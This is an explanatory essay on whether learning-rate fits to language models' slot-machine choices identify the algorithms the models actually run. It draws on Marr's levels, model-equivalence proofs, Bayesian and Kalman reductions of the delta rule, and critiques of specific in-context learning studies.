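# Whether behavioral model fits reveal the algorithms language models actually run

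## Levels of description, learning rules and model fitting

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Researchers also test language models in experiments that psychologists first designed for people and animals, and they often analyze the results as psychologists do, by fitting a learning model. They write down a simple rule by which a subject might learn from reward, adjust the rule's parameters until it predicts the recorded choices as well as it can, and then treat the adjusted parameters as facts about the subject. The rule's behavioral fit is how well it predicts the choices.

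Suppose a language model plays two slot machines. Before each round, the prompt lists the model's earlier picks and their payouts, and the model answers with its next pick. After a hundred rounds, a researcher fits the delta rule to the picks. This rule keeps an estimated value for each machine and, after every play, moves that machine's value a fixed fraction of the way toward the payout. The rule predicts the picks well when this fraction, called the learning rate, is 0.3. The researcher concludes that the language model stores a value for each machine and, after every play, moves that machine's value 30 percent of the way toward the payout.

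The network may store values and correct them as the delta rule describes, but a good fit shows only that the rule predicts the network's picks. The researcher has not looked inside the network, where the values and corrections would have to exist. Some people would treat the delta rule only as an as-if model, which predicts behavior without claiming that its variables exist in the system. Anyone who wants to claim that the network runs the delta rule needs to know what evidence, beyond a good fit, would justify that conclusion.

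### Marr's three levels

Marr (1982), a vision neuroscientist, argued that fully understanding any information-processing device requires three levels of description, which he illustrated with a cash register.

The computational level covers what a device does and why. A cash register adds prices rather than multiplying them because addition matches what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing costs nothing, returning an item cancels its price, and the total stays the same if the goods are reordered or split into two piles. The algorithmic level covers how the device represents numbers and what steps it takes with them. Most registers work with decimal digits, start from the rightmost column and carry, but a machine could also add in binary. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out these steps. A child who adds from right to left with pencil and paper may be using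 the same algorithm as the register with a different physical implementation.

The levels constrain one another only loosely. We can know that the register adds without knowing whether it works in decimal or binary, and we can know both without knowing whether it is built from wires or cogwheels.

Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, stress that the computational level includes why a device computes the function it does, a part that readers of Marr tend to drop. Explaining this requires looking at the device's environment. With slot machines, every past payout from a machine deserves the same weight if the odds never change, but recent payouts deserve more if the odds drift. So if we find that a language model relies on recent payouts, we learn something about its function from histories to picks and the sort of environment that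 function would suit, but not how the network computes it.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to language models. In one of its examples, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97 percent of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17 percent of the time when it was 29. The likely reason is that 30 appears more often in ordinary text, which GPT-4 was trained to predict. This purely computational explanation accounts for the pattern of errors but gives almost no information about the steps by which GPT-4 counts.

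Ku and colleagues place a network's units and connections at the implementation level. The older four-level scheme in Marr and Poggio's *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* may suit language models better, because it separates the mechanisms that carry out an algorithm from the hardware underneath. In a language model, this would separate the parts of the network that move information from the chips it runs on.

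### The same function or the same steps

The delta rule can describe a language model at either of Marr's upper two levels. At the computational level, it only summarizes which choices follow which histories, while at the algorithmic level, it is a hypothesis about the steps that lead from history to choice.

In *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, Buller explains weak and strong equivalence with an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan. Given the inputs 1 to 6, a computer outputs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126. One program that produces these outputs computes (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) and adds n. Another computes the same product and adds 2n − n. The two programs are weakly equivalent because they give the same output for every input. They are not strongly equivalent, because computing 2n − n takes the computer through a different sequence of states. Strong equivalence requires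 that the intermediate states of the two procedures match one to one and that the steps between those states also correspond.

Flanagan was inclined to accept both programs as good explanations of the computer's behavior. Buller objects that they are incompatible hypotheses about what the computer does between input and output, so at most one is true. He also points out that if any procedure computes a function, indefinitely many others do too. A record of inputs and outputs is therefore not enough to identify which procedure the computer runs.

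The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn wanted psychological models to be strongly equivalent to the processes they describe. In *Constraining Functional Architecture* (1984), a chapter of his book *Computation and Cognition*, he considered what other evidence could establish this. People can think aloud while they solve a problem, though they skip steps and sometimes make up a tidy story afterwards. Their errors are also evidence. Researchers who studied children's subtraction mistakes had to assume many small, separate procedures to explain what had looked like random slips. Reaction times are a third source. Buller describes Saul Sternberg's classic 1966 memory experiment, in which people saw a list of one to six digits and then had to say whether a given digit had been on it. They took longer when the list was longer, but the digit's position on the list made no difference, so they apparently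 scanned to the end even after they had found it. A search that stops at the target gives the same answers, so only the timing distinguishes the two.

Behavioral evidence can still help distinguish algorithms, because weakly equivalent algorithms agree on every input, while an experiment tests only some inputs. Marr observed that different algorithms tend to fail in different ways when an experimenter pushes them to their limits or withholds information they need. He and Poggio had proposed two algorithms for matching the images from the two eyes, both based on the same computational theory. Perceptual experiments of this kind convinced him that the brain did not use the first and that the second was roughly right. Testing more behavior in better-chosen situations can therefore rule out candidates that fit a single experiment, but it cannot distinguish algorithms that agree on every input.

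Pylyshyn also pointed out that every description of an algorithm assumes a set of basic operations that the underlying machine can perform. If the delta rule is read as an algorithm for the slot machines, it assumes that the machine can store a value from round to round, compute the error by subtraction, and write the corrected value back.

### One trial in numbers

In symbols the delta rule, which psychologists also call the Rescorla-Wagner rule, is

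V ← V + α(r − V)

Here V is the current value (expected payout) of the machine just played, r is the actual payout, and α is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. The difference r − V is the prediction error.

Values alone do not make a choice. The usual companion is the softmax rule, which turns values into probabilities:

P(left) = exp(βV_left) / [exp(βV_left) + exp(βV_right)]

The parameter β sets how strictly choices follow the values. When β is zero, the player picks at random, and as β grows, the player picks the higher-valued machine more often.

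Suppose both machines have an estimated value of 0.5, with α = 0.3 and β = 5. The language model plays left and wins 1. The prediction error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the value of left rises by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 to 0.65. Right stays at 0.5. The probability of picking left next time is then 1 / (1 + exp(−5 × 0.15)), or about 0.68. If left had paid nothing, its value would have dropped to 0.35 and the probability to about 0.32.

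Two studies that both report a learning rate of 0.3 may be describing rather different behavior, because the effect of the learning rate depends on the rest of the rule. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) starts from a "forgetting" version in which the machine left unplayed also loses value, as if it had paid nothing. On the winning trial above, the value of right would fall from 0.5 to 0.35, and the probability of choosing left would be 0.82 instead of 0.68, with the same α and β.

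The delta rule is the simplest case of model-free learning, which learns the value of actions directly from the rewards that follow them. A model-free learner keeps no record of where actions lead, so when its surroundings change it has to relearn by trial and error. Model-based planning chooses actions by working out where each one leads and what reward it would bring. If a planner is told that a reward has moved to another room, it can change its route before collecting any reward on the new one.

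### Likelihood and the comparison of models

To find the best α and β, researchers ask how probable the whole sequence of picks would be under each setting. For every round they take the history up to that point, compute the probability the rule gives to the pick that actually followed, and add up the logarithms:

LL = Σ ln P(actual pick in round t, given the history before it)

If the language model picks left again after its win, that round adds ln 0.68, about −0.39, to the log-likelihood, compared with ln 0.32, about −1.14, if it switches to right. The settings with the highest total across rounds are the maximum-likelihood estimates, and a reported learning rate of 0.3 is normally one of these estimates.

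A rule with more parameters will almost always reach a higher total, if only because it can bend itself around accidents in the data. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, a tutorial built around this very slot-machine task, give the extreme case of a model with one parameter per choice. It fits perfectly and explains nothing. The Bayesian Information Criterion, or BIC, therefore charges for parameters:

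BIC = −2 LL + k ln(n)

with k the number of parameters and n the number of choices. The lowest score wins. Say the delta rule reaches an LL of −50 on a hundred picks. With two parameters its BIC is 100 + 2 × 4.61, or 109.2. A richer rule adds a habit of repeating recent picks, which costs two more parameters, and reaches −48. Its BIC is 96 + 4 × 4.61, or 114.4, so the delta rule wins although it fits slightly worse.

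Differences in BIC also convert into an approximate Bayes factor, the number of times more probable the data are under one model than under another. The formula is exp(ΔBIC/2), which for these two rules gives about 13.5 in favor of the delta rule. This is strong evidence, but only against the one rival. *Predicting continuous outcomes*, a study of human learning, similarly compared a simple delta rule with a competitor it calls the Distributed Model. The competitor fitted almost every participant better, with Bayes factors above 10 in all four experiments. Without that competitor in the candidate set, the set of models under comparison, each participant would still have had a best-fitting learning rate, but no one could have told from that rate that another model fitted better.

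Wilson and Collins call this limitation the elephant in the room, because the comparison ranks only the models someone thought to include, and there are infinitely many others. They recommend several checks, including simulating players with known parameters to see whether the fit recovers them. In their thousand simulated players, the fit recovered the delta rule's parameters fairly well, and did best when β was between 1 and 10. They note that this is the best case, since the delta rule did produce the data. The check shows that 0.3 is a trustworthy estimate if the player uses the delta rule, but it doesn't test whether the player uses it.

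Another check is to simulate players from each candidate model and see whether the comparison identifies the model that generated the data. When the simulated choices were highly random, the comparison correctly identified the most complex of the five models only 30 percent of the time.

A model can even fit behavior better than a rival while being unable to produce that behavior on its own. Wilson and Collins describe a demonstration by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, who simulated a learner on a task where the good option turns bad partway through. They fitted two models to the learner's choices. One repeated rewarded choices and dropped unrewarded ones, while the other tended to repeat recent choices regardless of reward. The second fitted better by every quantitative measure because the learner's choices came in long runs, but when simulated on its own it could not have switched after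 the good option turned bad. Its likelihood was high because it predicted each choice from the learner's own previous choices, which already reflected learning that the model could not do.

### What a transformer does with the history

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). In the slot-machine game, the sequence contains the instructions, then the earlier picks and payouts in order.

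For each token, the network keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which carries intermediate results through a stack of layers. Each layer reads from the stream and adds to it. One part of the layer, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, weighted by what those tokens contain. The rest of the layer processes each token separately. After the final layer, the network uses the stream at the last token to compute probabilities for the next token. In this game, only the probability of "left" relative to that of "right" matters.

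Training set the network's weights, the strengths of its connections, before the game, and no payout changes them. If the network's picks still improve from round to round, this is in-context learning, which means improvement within one prompt. The fitted learning rate of 0.3 is therefore different from the learning rate engineers use to train a network.

A transformer cannot easily run the delta rule literally. The rule repeatedly updates a stored value, and each update builds on the last. But a layer can use only what lower layers computed at earlier tokens, so each successive update needs at least one more layer. A network of fifty layers therefore cannot carry out a hundred rounds of updates this way unless the model writes a running tally into its answers and reads it back. Reaction times are also little help in identifying the algorithm, since every token passes through the same layers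 whether the choice is hard or easy.

However, the prompt still contains the whole history. At every round the network could go back over the listed payouts and give recent ones more weight, without carrying over a value from the previous round or computing a prediction error.

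## Mathematics: different algorithms that produce the same choices

A few lines of algebra show that a player that rereads the listed payouts before every pick can make exactly the same choices as one that stores a value and corrects it. Similar algebra shows that two kinds of Bayesian learner reduce to the delta rule.

### Storing a value or rereading the history

Take a single machine, and let V_t be its value after t plays. We can rewrite the delta rule as

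V_t = (1 − α)V_(t−1) + αr_t

The new value mixes the old value with the latest payout, r_t. But the old value is itself a mixture of this kind, so we can substitute for it:

V_t = (1 − α)²V_(t−2) + α(1 − α)r_(t−1) + αr_t

Repeating the substitution back to the first play leaves

V_t = (1 − α)^t V_0 + α Σ (1 − α)^(t−k) r_k

where the sum runs over all plays from k = 1 to t. The only value left on the right is the starting value V_0. The rest is a list of payouts, and each payout's weight shrinks by a factor of 1 − α with every later play. The weights, including the one on V_0, add up to 1.

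Suppose α = 0.3, the starting value is 0.5, and the machine pays 1, 0, 1 and 1.

| Play | Payout | Stored value after this play | Weight of this payout after play 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.650 | 0.103 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.455 | 0.147 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.619 | 0.210 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.733 | 0.300 |

The player that stores a value works down the third column and ends at 0.733. The player that rereads never computes that column. It adds the weights of the three wins (0.103 + 0.210 + 0.300) to 0.240 × 0.5 for the starting value, and also gets 0.733.

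If both players feed their values into the same softmax rule, they have the same choice probabilities after every possible history, which makes them observationally equivalent. The researcher who fitted a learning rate of 0.3 can still say that the latest payout carries 30 percent of the weight, because that is true of both players. But the researcher can't tell from the choices whether a player stores a value and corrects it, which only one of them does.

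In the "forgetting" version of the rule, where the unplayed machine also loses value, a logistic regression on past rounds can give the same choice probabilities without tracking values. The log-odds of picking left are a weighted sum of recent wins. With α = 0.3 and β = 5, a win on the left adds 1.5 to the log-odds in the next round, 1.05 in the round after that, and so on. *Choice history effects in mice and humans improve reward harvesting efficiency* works through a similar equivalence for a richer model, which also keeps a fast-fading and a slow-fading trace of past choices.

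People may do something closer to recalling individual payouts than to storing a running average. *Reminders of past choices bias decisions for reward in humans* (Bornstein, Khaw and colleagues, 2017) tested a model in which the player recalls one past payout from each machine at random and compares them. Recent payouts are more likely to be recalled, with the same weights as in the table. Recalling very many payouts and averaging them would match the delta rule, but recalling only one does not. This is because softmax is nonlinear, so averaging the payouts before applying it gives a different result from averaging the choice probabilities afterward. For example, suppose the left machine has paid 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the right machine, still unplayed, has its starting value of 0.5. With β = 5, the delta rule picks left with probability 0.76 and the one-memory player does so with probability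 0.70.

Bornstein and colleagues fitted both models to 20 people, who had each made 300 choices among four machines. The one-memory model fitted all 20 better. The average fitted learning rates were nearly the same, 0.78 for the delta rule and 0.73 for the one-memory model. But in the one-memory model, this number sets how strongly memory favors recent rounds, and the model never corrects a value.

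### Counting wins and losses

Now suppose that a machine pays either 1 or 0, with a fixed but unknown chance of paying. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over what that chance might be, and revises it after every outcome. The usual prior here is the Beta distribution, whose two parameters a and b work like an imaginary record of a wins and b losses. After n real outcomes, s of them wins, the learner's mean estimate is

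m_n = (a + s) / (a + b + n)

Another outcome r adds r to the top and 1 to the bottom. Since a + s equals (a + b + n)m_n, the new mean is

m_(n+1) = [(a + b + n)m_n + r] / (a + b + n + 1) = m_n + (r − m_n) / (a + b + n + 1)

This update is the delta rule with a learning rate of 1/(a + b + n + 1). Under a uniform prior, where a = b = 1, the first four rates are 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6. The learner can get the same estimates by keeping two counts and dividing, without ever computing the prediction error that appears in the rearranged formula. So if researchers train a network until its answers are Bayes-optimal, they still can't tell from those answers whether it keeps counts or corrects its previous estimate using prediction errors.

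This Bayesian learner and a delta rule with a constant learning rate do make different choices. The Bayesian learner gives every outcome equal weight, so three wins and a loss bring its estimate to 0.667 in any order. The delta rule with α = 0.3 reaches 0.733 if the loss comes second and 0.580 if it comes last.

The difference disappears if the learner gradually forgets old outcomes by multiplying both counts by 0.7 before adding each new one. The total count N then settles at 10/3, the solution of N = 0.7N + 1, and the learning rate settles at 1/N, or 0.3. If the learner starts with a = b = 5/3, the rate is 0.3 from the first play, and its estimates match the stored values in the table at every step.

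*Tweedie's Formula and Score-Driven Updating* (2026) shows that the exact Bayesian mean follows an error-driven update for a large family of outcome distributions, provided the prior keeps its form after each observation. The size of the update depends on the strength of the prior. The paper credits Harvey and Fernandes with showing in 1989 that this kind of forgetting produces exponentially weighted forecasts.

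### Tracking a payout that drifts

A learner that assumes fixed odds will adapt more and more slowly, which is a mistake if the odds change. The Kalman filter is the Bayesian learner for a payout that drifts. Piray and Daw (2020), in *A simple model for learning in volatile environments*, set out the simplest case. The machine's true average payout takes a random step each round, with variance v, and the player sees that average plus some noise, with variance σ². The filter keeps an estimate m and a variance w, which measures how unsure it is of m:

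k_t = (w_(t−1) + v) / (w_(t−1) + v + σ²)

m_t = m_(t−1) + k_t(r_t − m_(t−1))

w_t = (1 − k_t)(w_(t−1) + v)

The middle line is the delta rule again, except that the learning rate k_t, called the Kalman gain, can change from round to round.

To find where it settles, write p for w + v, the uncertainty just before a payout arrives. The payout removes a fraction k of p, and the next random step adds v. The two balance when kp = v. Since k = p/(p + σ²), this means that

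p² = v(p + σ²)

With a drift variance of 1 and a noise variance of 6, the equation becomes p² − p − 6 = 0, which gives p = 3 and k = 3/(3 + 6) = 1/3. The learning rate approaches 1/3 quickly. If w starts at 6, the first five learning rates are about 0.54, 0.41, 0.37, 0.35 and 0.34.

*Uncertainty–guided learning with scaled prediction errors in the basal ganglia* derives the general formula and concludes that a settled Kalman filter is equivalent to the Rescorla-Wagner rule with the best learning rate for that environment. It also proposes a model of learning in the brain in which noise shrinks the prediction error instead of the learning rate. The arithmetic is the same either way, so even when a system computes a prediction error, we cannot tell from its choices whether it scales the error or the learning rate.

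We also can't infer what the player believes about the machine from a fitted rate of 1/3. *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity* explains that drift and noise have opposite effects on the learning rate. A drift variance of 2 with a noise variance of 12 also gives 1/3, as does any other pair with the same ratio.

### How much choices can settle

The delta rule, recency-weighted rereading, and the forgetful counter that starts with 5/3 imaginary wins and losses give the same choice probabilities after every history, so no choice data can distinguish them. If one of them fits a language model well, the others fit exactly as well, and a researcher can claim only that the model uses one of these algorithms or one that behaves much like them.

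Other algorithms differ only on histories that may be rare in an experiment. The Kalman filter and a delta rule with α = 1/3 are nearly identical once the filter's learning rate has settled for a machine played every round. But the filter's uncertainty about a machine grows while that machine goes unplayed. After ten rounds without a play, eleven random steps will separate the machine's last observed payout from its next, and the filter's learning rate on that next play will be (2 + 11)/(2 + 11 + 6), or about 0.68. The delta rule would still use 1/3. If the record contains few such returns, both algorithms fit well, and a thousand more rounds of the same kind would barely help distinguish them. The fit supports either algorithm on the histories tested, but a broader claim needs an experiment built around the histories on which they disagree.

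Other algorithms differ on ordinary histories, but only slightly. In the example above, the delta rule picked left with probability 0.76 and the one-memory player with probability 0.70. If the player uses the delta rule, each such choice favors it by about 0.01 in log-likelihood on average. A Bayes factor of 10 would therefore take roughly 220 choices, even if we already knew the parameters. If we have to fit β, the choices must also come from varied histories, because lowering β from 5 to about 3.6 makes the delta rule give 0.70 on this history too. In such cases a better fit is evidence about the algorithm, but a small study can easily favor the wrong one. For this reason, Bornstein and colleagues simulated players of both kinds to check that choices alone could distinguish them.

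### Images, propositions and memory search

Psychologists ran into this problem in the 1970s while debating mental images. Some held that people store what they see in a spatial format, rather like a picture, and others that they store it as propositions, abstract statements about what is where. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that psychologists could not use behavior to tell the two formats apart, because a theory of representation predicts nothing until someone specifies the processes that operate on the representation.

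His proof splits a theory into an encoding step E, which turns a stimulus into an internal state, a transformation T, which turns one state into another, and a decoding step D, which turns a state into a response. Now let f be a recoding that gives every state of the theory a different state in a rival format, so that we can always undo it. The rival theory encodes stimuli directly into the new format. Its transformation is

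T* = f·T·f⁻¹

which means: undo the recoding, apply the old transformation, and recode the result. Its decoding step undoes the recoding and then applies D. Every stimulus leads to the same response as before.

Suppose one player uses the delta rule to store each machine's value, V, and prefers the machine with the larger value. Another player stores each machine's expected shortfall, U = 1 − V, and prefers the machine with the smaller one. When a win raises V from 0.5 to 0.65, it lowers U from 0.5 to 0.35. The two players always make the same choices because the machine with the larger V also has the smaller U.

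The rival theory also goes through matching steps in the same order, so Anderson could extend the argument to response times by assuming that its steps are fast enough to produce the same response times. His example was an experiment in which people decide whether a tilted letter is normal or mirror-reversed. An image theorist can suppose that the mind rotates a grid of dots in small steps until the letter is upright. A propositional theorist can suppose that the mind holds a list of line segments, lengths and angles, and changes the orientation angle in equally small steps.

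Anderson still thought models could be tested. If the data refute a model, they refute all its equivalents too, and no model of the time accounted for all the results on imagery. He also noted that a model that mimics another may need clumsy extra assumptions, or may have to run some operations more slowly than it could, which would be odd in an efficient mind. Only physiological data could settle the format of the representation outright, and he thought such data were unlikely to become available.

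Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem did not support these conclusions. He listed five fallacies, including the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories. No such function connects the states of our two slot-machine players. When payouts vary in size, many different lists lead to the same value, so the list can't be recovered from the value, and Anderson's proof does not cover the pair. The players are still equivalent because both choose by the value alone. Hayes-Roth also denied that a model deserves equal credit merely because it can be made to fit data that supported its rival.

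Memory search is a second case. In Sternberg's experiment, response times rose in a straight line with the length of the list, and many took this to mean that people check the digits one at a time. Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, explains why the result did not justify that conclusion. Sternberg had ruled out parallel searches in which each item is processed at full speed regardless of the number of items, since their times rise along a flattening curve, but not parallel searches in which the items share a limited capacity.

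Suppose a serial search takes an average of 40 milliseconds per digit, with exponentially distributed times. A parallel search could divide the same capacity among all the digits at once and, whenever one finishes, reassign its share to the rest. A digit would then finish every 40 milliseconds on average, so five digits would take an average of 200 milliseconds in either search, with the same spread of times. Townsend helped to prove such equivalences in the 1970s, and he complained that researchers continued to interpret straight lines as serial search. When nobody challenges a convention like this, he warned, "The 'as if serial' becomes 'the serial.'" Researchers can similarly come to treat a learning rate, which is a parameter of an as-if model, as a property of the learner.

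But Townsend mainly argued that better experiments can separate serial from parallel search. In one design, every item on the screen is a target, so the person can answer as soon as any of them registers. A serial search takes equally long however many targets there are, while most parallel searches get faster with more targets. Results from this design mostly favored parallel search. Each such test has its own assumptions, and Townsend expected the answers to hold only for the task tested. Two decades later, Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011), in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, still found serial and parallel models "shockingly hard to tell apart", partly because researchers had confused the order of processing with its capacity and with the rule for stopping.

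### Breaking the tie in a transformer

Psychologists have relied mostly on response times to distinguish algorithms that produce the same choices, but response times are little help with a transformer. If a language model reasons in writing before it picks, the length of the text varies, but that length measures only the written steps, not the ones inside the layers. Buller argues more generally that neither processing times nor verbal reports can help us choose between computational models unless the states in those models correspond to types of physical state.

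We can learn more from resource limits, because we know exactly how a transformer is built. A network with too few layers to apply the delta-rule updates one after another could still combine them differently. Two consecutive updates are equivalent to one larger update of the same form, so a network could merge the rounds in pairs, then merge the pairs, and cover a hundred rounds in seven stages. Rereading needs even less depth. Attention computes its weights by exponentiating scores, so if the score falls by 0.357 for each round further back, the weight is multiplied by 0.7. For a machine played every round, one attention step could therefore produce the delta rule's weighting, except for the starting value's share, which soon becomes negligible. Limited depth is therefore evidence against the step-by-step delta rule in long games, but several other algorithms remain possible.

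Language models also make it easier to distinguish algorithms that behave similarly but not identically. A researcher can run the same network on any history as often as needed, with nothing carried over from earlier sessions. If the developer exposes next-token probabilities, the researcher can see the difference between 0.76 and 0.70 in one reading instead of estimating it from hundreds of picks. These advantages don't help distinguish algorithms that agree on every history.

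To distinguish algorithms that produce the same choices, researchers have to look inside the network. They can record and change every number in it, which gives them the data that Anderson thought unlikely. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the standard way to test an algorithm with such changes. Researchers propose which part of the network's activity carries which variable, such as the value of the left machine. They then run the network on two histories, copy that activity from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm's output would if the same variable were swapped. The more swaps match, the better the evidence that the network implements the algorithm, at least approximately. A player that stores values and one that rereads payouts have different intermediate variables, so they can respond differently to the same swap.

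But the researcher has to choose how to translate activity into variables, which raises the same problem as Anderson's recoding f. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if the translation can be as complicated as we like. Most studies avoid this by allowing only linear translations, on the hypothesis that networks encode features linearly. A successful swap is therefore evidence for the delta rule only to the extent that this restriction is justified.

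## What studies fitting learning rates to language models found and claimed

The main studies that fit learning rates to language models use the models' choices, not measurements inside the network. They compare versions of the delta rule only with one another, so they can show which version predicts the choices best, but not whether an algorithm that counts wins or rereads the prompt would predict them equally well.

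### Separate learning rates for good and bad surprises

*In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Claude 1.2, an early Anthropic model, played slot machines in four imaginary casinos. Each casino had two machines, and each machine had a 25 or 75 percent chance of paying half a dollar and otherwise paid nothing. The prompt listed all earlier payouts, and Claude answered with the letter of a machine. Claude made 96 choices in each of 50 runs.

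The researchers fitted each run with the ordinary delta rule and with a model that had two learning rates, α+ for payouts better than expected and α− for payouts worse than expected. The two-rate model fit better, with an average posterior probability of 0.94, and α+ averaged 0.86 while α− averaged 0.08. In their preprint, Schubert and colleagues identify the language model as Claude v1.3 and report nearly the same figures (0.93, 0.87 and 0.10).

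Taken literally, these rates describe a player that learns a lot from a win and almost nothing from a loss. If a win counts as 1 and a machine's value starts at 0.5, one win raises the value to 0.93, and it then takes eight losses in a row to bring it back below 0.5.

Seven other language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku, showed the same asymmetry. In a second experiment, the prompt also gave the payout of the machine Claude had not chosen, and the fit put more weight on bad news than on good news for that machine. In a third experiment, some lines of the record described plays by "someone else". The best-fitting model had two unequal learning rates for Claude's own plays but a single rate for the other player's. People show similar patterns in comparable experiments, and so did small transformers the researchers trained on these tasks.

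These results show how Claude's choices depend on the record and its wording. Schubert and colleagues make a stronger claim, that in-context learning "implements an asymmetric updating rule", but they caution that "another auxiliary computational process could potentially be explaining the observed pattern". To find out, they suggest two tests, both of which assume that the network has neurons that encode negative and positive prediction errors. Disabling the neurons for negative errors should make the model more optimistic, and swapping their activity with that of the neurons for positive errors should make it pessimistic.

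### What a posterior probability of 0.94 leaves open

The posterior probability of a model m comes from the BIC scores of all the candidates:

P(m) = exp(−BIC_m/2) / Σ exp(−BIC_i/2)

The candidate models' posterior probabilities always add up to 1, so a poor model can get a high probability if the others are worse. Suppose that on 96 choices the plain delta rule reaches a log-likelihood of −60 and the two-rate rule −55. Their BICs are 129.1 and 123.7, which gives the two-rate rule a posterior probability of 0.94. Yet the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigned to the actual choices is only about 0.56, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

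Those log-likelihoods are hypothetical, but Schubert and colleagues report no measure of absolute fit that would rule out such a case. They also don't report simulating choices from the fitted models in the casino task to check whether the models behave like Claude.

The researchers mention Bayesian models of this kind of task in a footnote but did not fit one. The comparison would have been feasible. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) could reliably distinguish a Bayesian learner from a delta-rule learner by their choices in a slot-machine task when the noise in those choices was low to moderate. It could recover learning rates only when they were fairly small. If that also holds in the casinos, the estimate of 0.86 is less trustworthy than the estimate of 0.08.

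Two other rival explanations are missing. A player could look up each machine in the record and count only its wins, so it would respond to wins and ignore losses without computing a prediction error. Or Claude could tend to repeat its own earlier picks, which wouldn't be surprising in a network trained to continue text. A player like this often stays with a machine after a loss, and a delta rule can reproduce that behavior with a low learning rate for losses. Repetition might also explain the third experiment, because the other player picked both machines equally often and copying those picks would favor neither.

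A repetition rule that predicted Claude's picks well would still have to pass the kind of simulation test Wilson and Collins describe, in which the better machine turns bad partway through. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) ran such a test on Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments. When Centaur played alone, it shifted only weakly away from the bad machine, and its runs varied a lot.

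### Payouts judged against their neighbors

*Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2025) used a larger set of candidate behavioral models and checked it more thoroughly. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral each played five slot-machine tasks. During the learning phase, each machine always appeared with the same one or two others, and the prompt listed the payouts of every machine in the group. A transfer test then offered new pairings without feedback.

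One task paired a machine that paid $18 on average with one that paid $15, and a machine that paid $33 with one that paid $36. When the prompt stated how the payouts compared in each round, three of the four language models strongly preferred the $18 machine to the $33 machine.

The eight candidate models came from three yes-or-no choices: whether payouts also count relative to the partner's, whether there are two learning rates, and whether β differs between the learning phase and the test. In the relative models, the delta rule learns from a mixed value instead of the raw payout:

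v = (1 − ω)x_abs + ωx_rel

Here x_abs is the payout's position between the lowest and highest payouts seen so far, and x_rel is its position within the current round. Ignoring random variation, the $18 machine has an x_abs of 0.14 and an x_rel of 1, while the $33 machine has an x_abs of 0.86 and an x_rel of 0. With ω = 0.5, their values are 0.57 and 0.43, so the $18 machine gets the higher value even though it pays less.

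Relative models fit best more often than absolute ones in four of the five tasks. Averaged over all tasks, ω was 0.11 with the plain prompt and 0.26 with the comparisons. The fitted learning rate was also higher for payouts that supported the current choice than for payouts that counted against it (0.49 versus 0.16 with the plain prompt).

Hayes and colleagues simulated players using each candidate model, and their comparison identified the correct model 66 percent of the time, against 12.5 percent by chance. When it selected the wrong model, that model was almost always a simpler one with the right kind of value. They also fitted the models to 29 runs at a time and predicted the thirtieth, with similar results, and plotted the fitted models against the actual choices. The absolute model with separate learning rates reproduced only some of the bias. Together, these results are good evidence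 that how a payout compares with others in its group affects the choices.

The model comparison doesn't test the delta rule, because all eight candidates use it. A player that rereads the payouts, converts each to v and weights it by recency would fit exactly as well as the single-rate models. Another player might combine a machine's average payout with a tally of how often it paid more than its partner. The $18 machine would pay more in nearly every round and the $33 machine would pay less in nearly every round, so this player could show the same bias without correcting a stored value. Hayes and colleagues point out that averaging the listed payouts would solve the task, but they fitted no model that works from the list. They nevertheless present their models as "an interpretable, mechanistic account" of in-context learning.

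Their interpretation of β has a similar problem. β fell from 17.9 in the learning phase to 11.1 in the transfer test, which they suggest might be a kind of forgetting, but the whole record was still in the prompt. Both research teams also set the language models' temperature, which controls the randomness of answers, to zero. The scatter that β describes therefore comes mostly from whatever the fitted rule leaves out, and a lower β may only mean that the rule predicts new pairings less well.

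### A low learning rate in a player that ignores payouts

Language models sometimes choose one machine almost every time, even when both pay equally well. Fitting the plain delta rule to these choices can give a low learning rate and a very high β. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that the model learns slowly but strongly exploits small differences in value.

A player that always picks left and ignores the payouts can produce the same estimates. Suppose the fitted rule starts both values at zero. Left pays half the time, so its value rises to around 0.5, while the value of right stays at zero. With α = 0.1 and β = 20, a loss lowers left's value from 0.5 to 0.45, and the probability of picking left remains above 0.999. The rule predicts the player almost perfectly, although the player has learned nothing. Getting the same estimates in a repeat experiment wouldn't show that the player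 learns, because a fixed preference would also produce stable estimates.

The obvious remedy is to include such preferences in the candidate models. Hayes and colleagues included a bonus for the first machine listed. The bonus averaged 1.18, enough to make a language model pick the first of two equally valued machines 76 percent of the time. Schubert and colleagues noticed that Claude favored the letters I and U and avoided X, Y and Z, so they left these letters out of the game. They also shuffled the order of the machines, but their fitted models had no term for position.

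### Older and newer language models

The language models in both studies are several generations old by late 2026, and we can't predict how current models would behave from the trends within the studies. In the Llama 2 family, Schubert and colleagues estimated that increasing model size from 7 to 70 billion parameters shrinks the gap between the two learning rates by about 0.27, while training on human feedback widens it by 0.21. Hayes and colleagues found the strongest relative-value bias in GPT-4, the most advanced model they tested.

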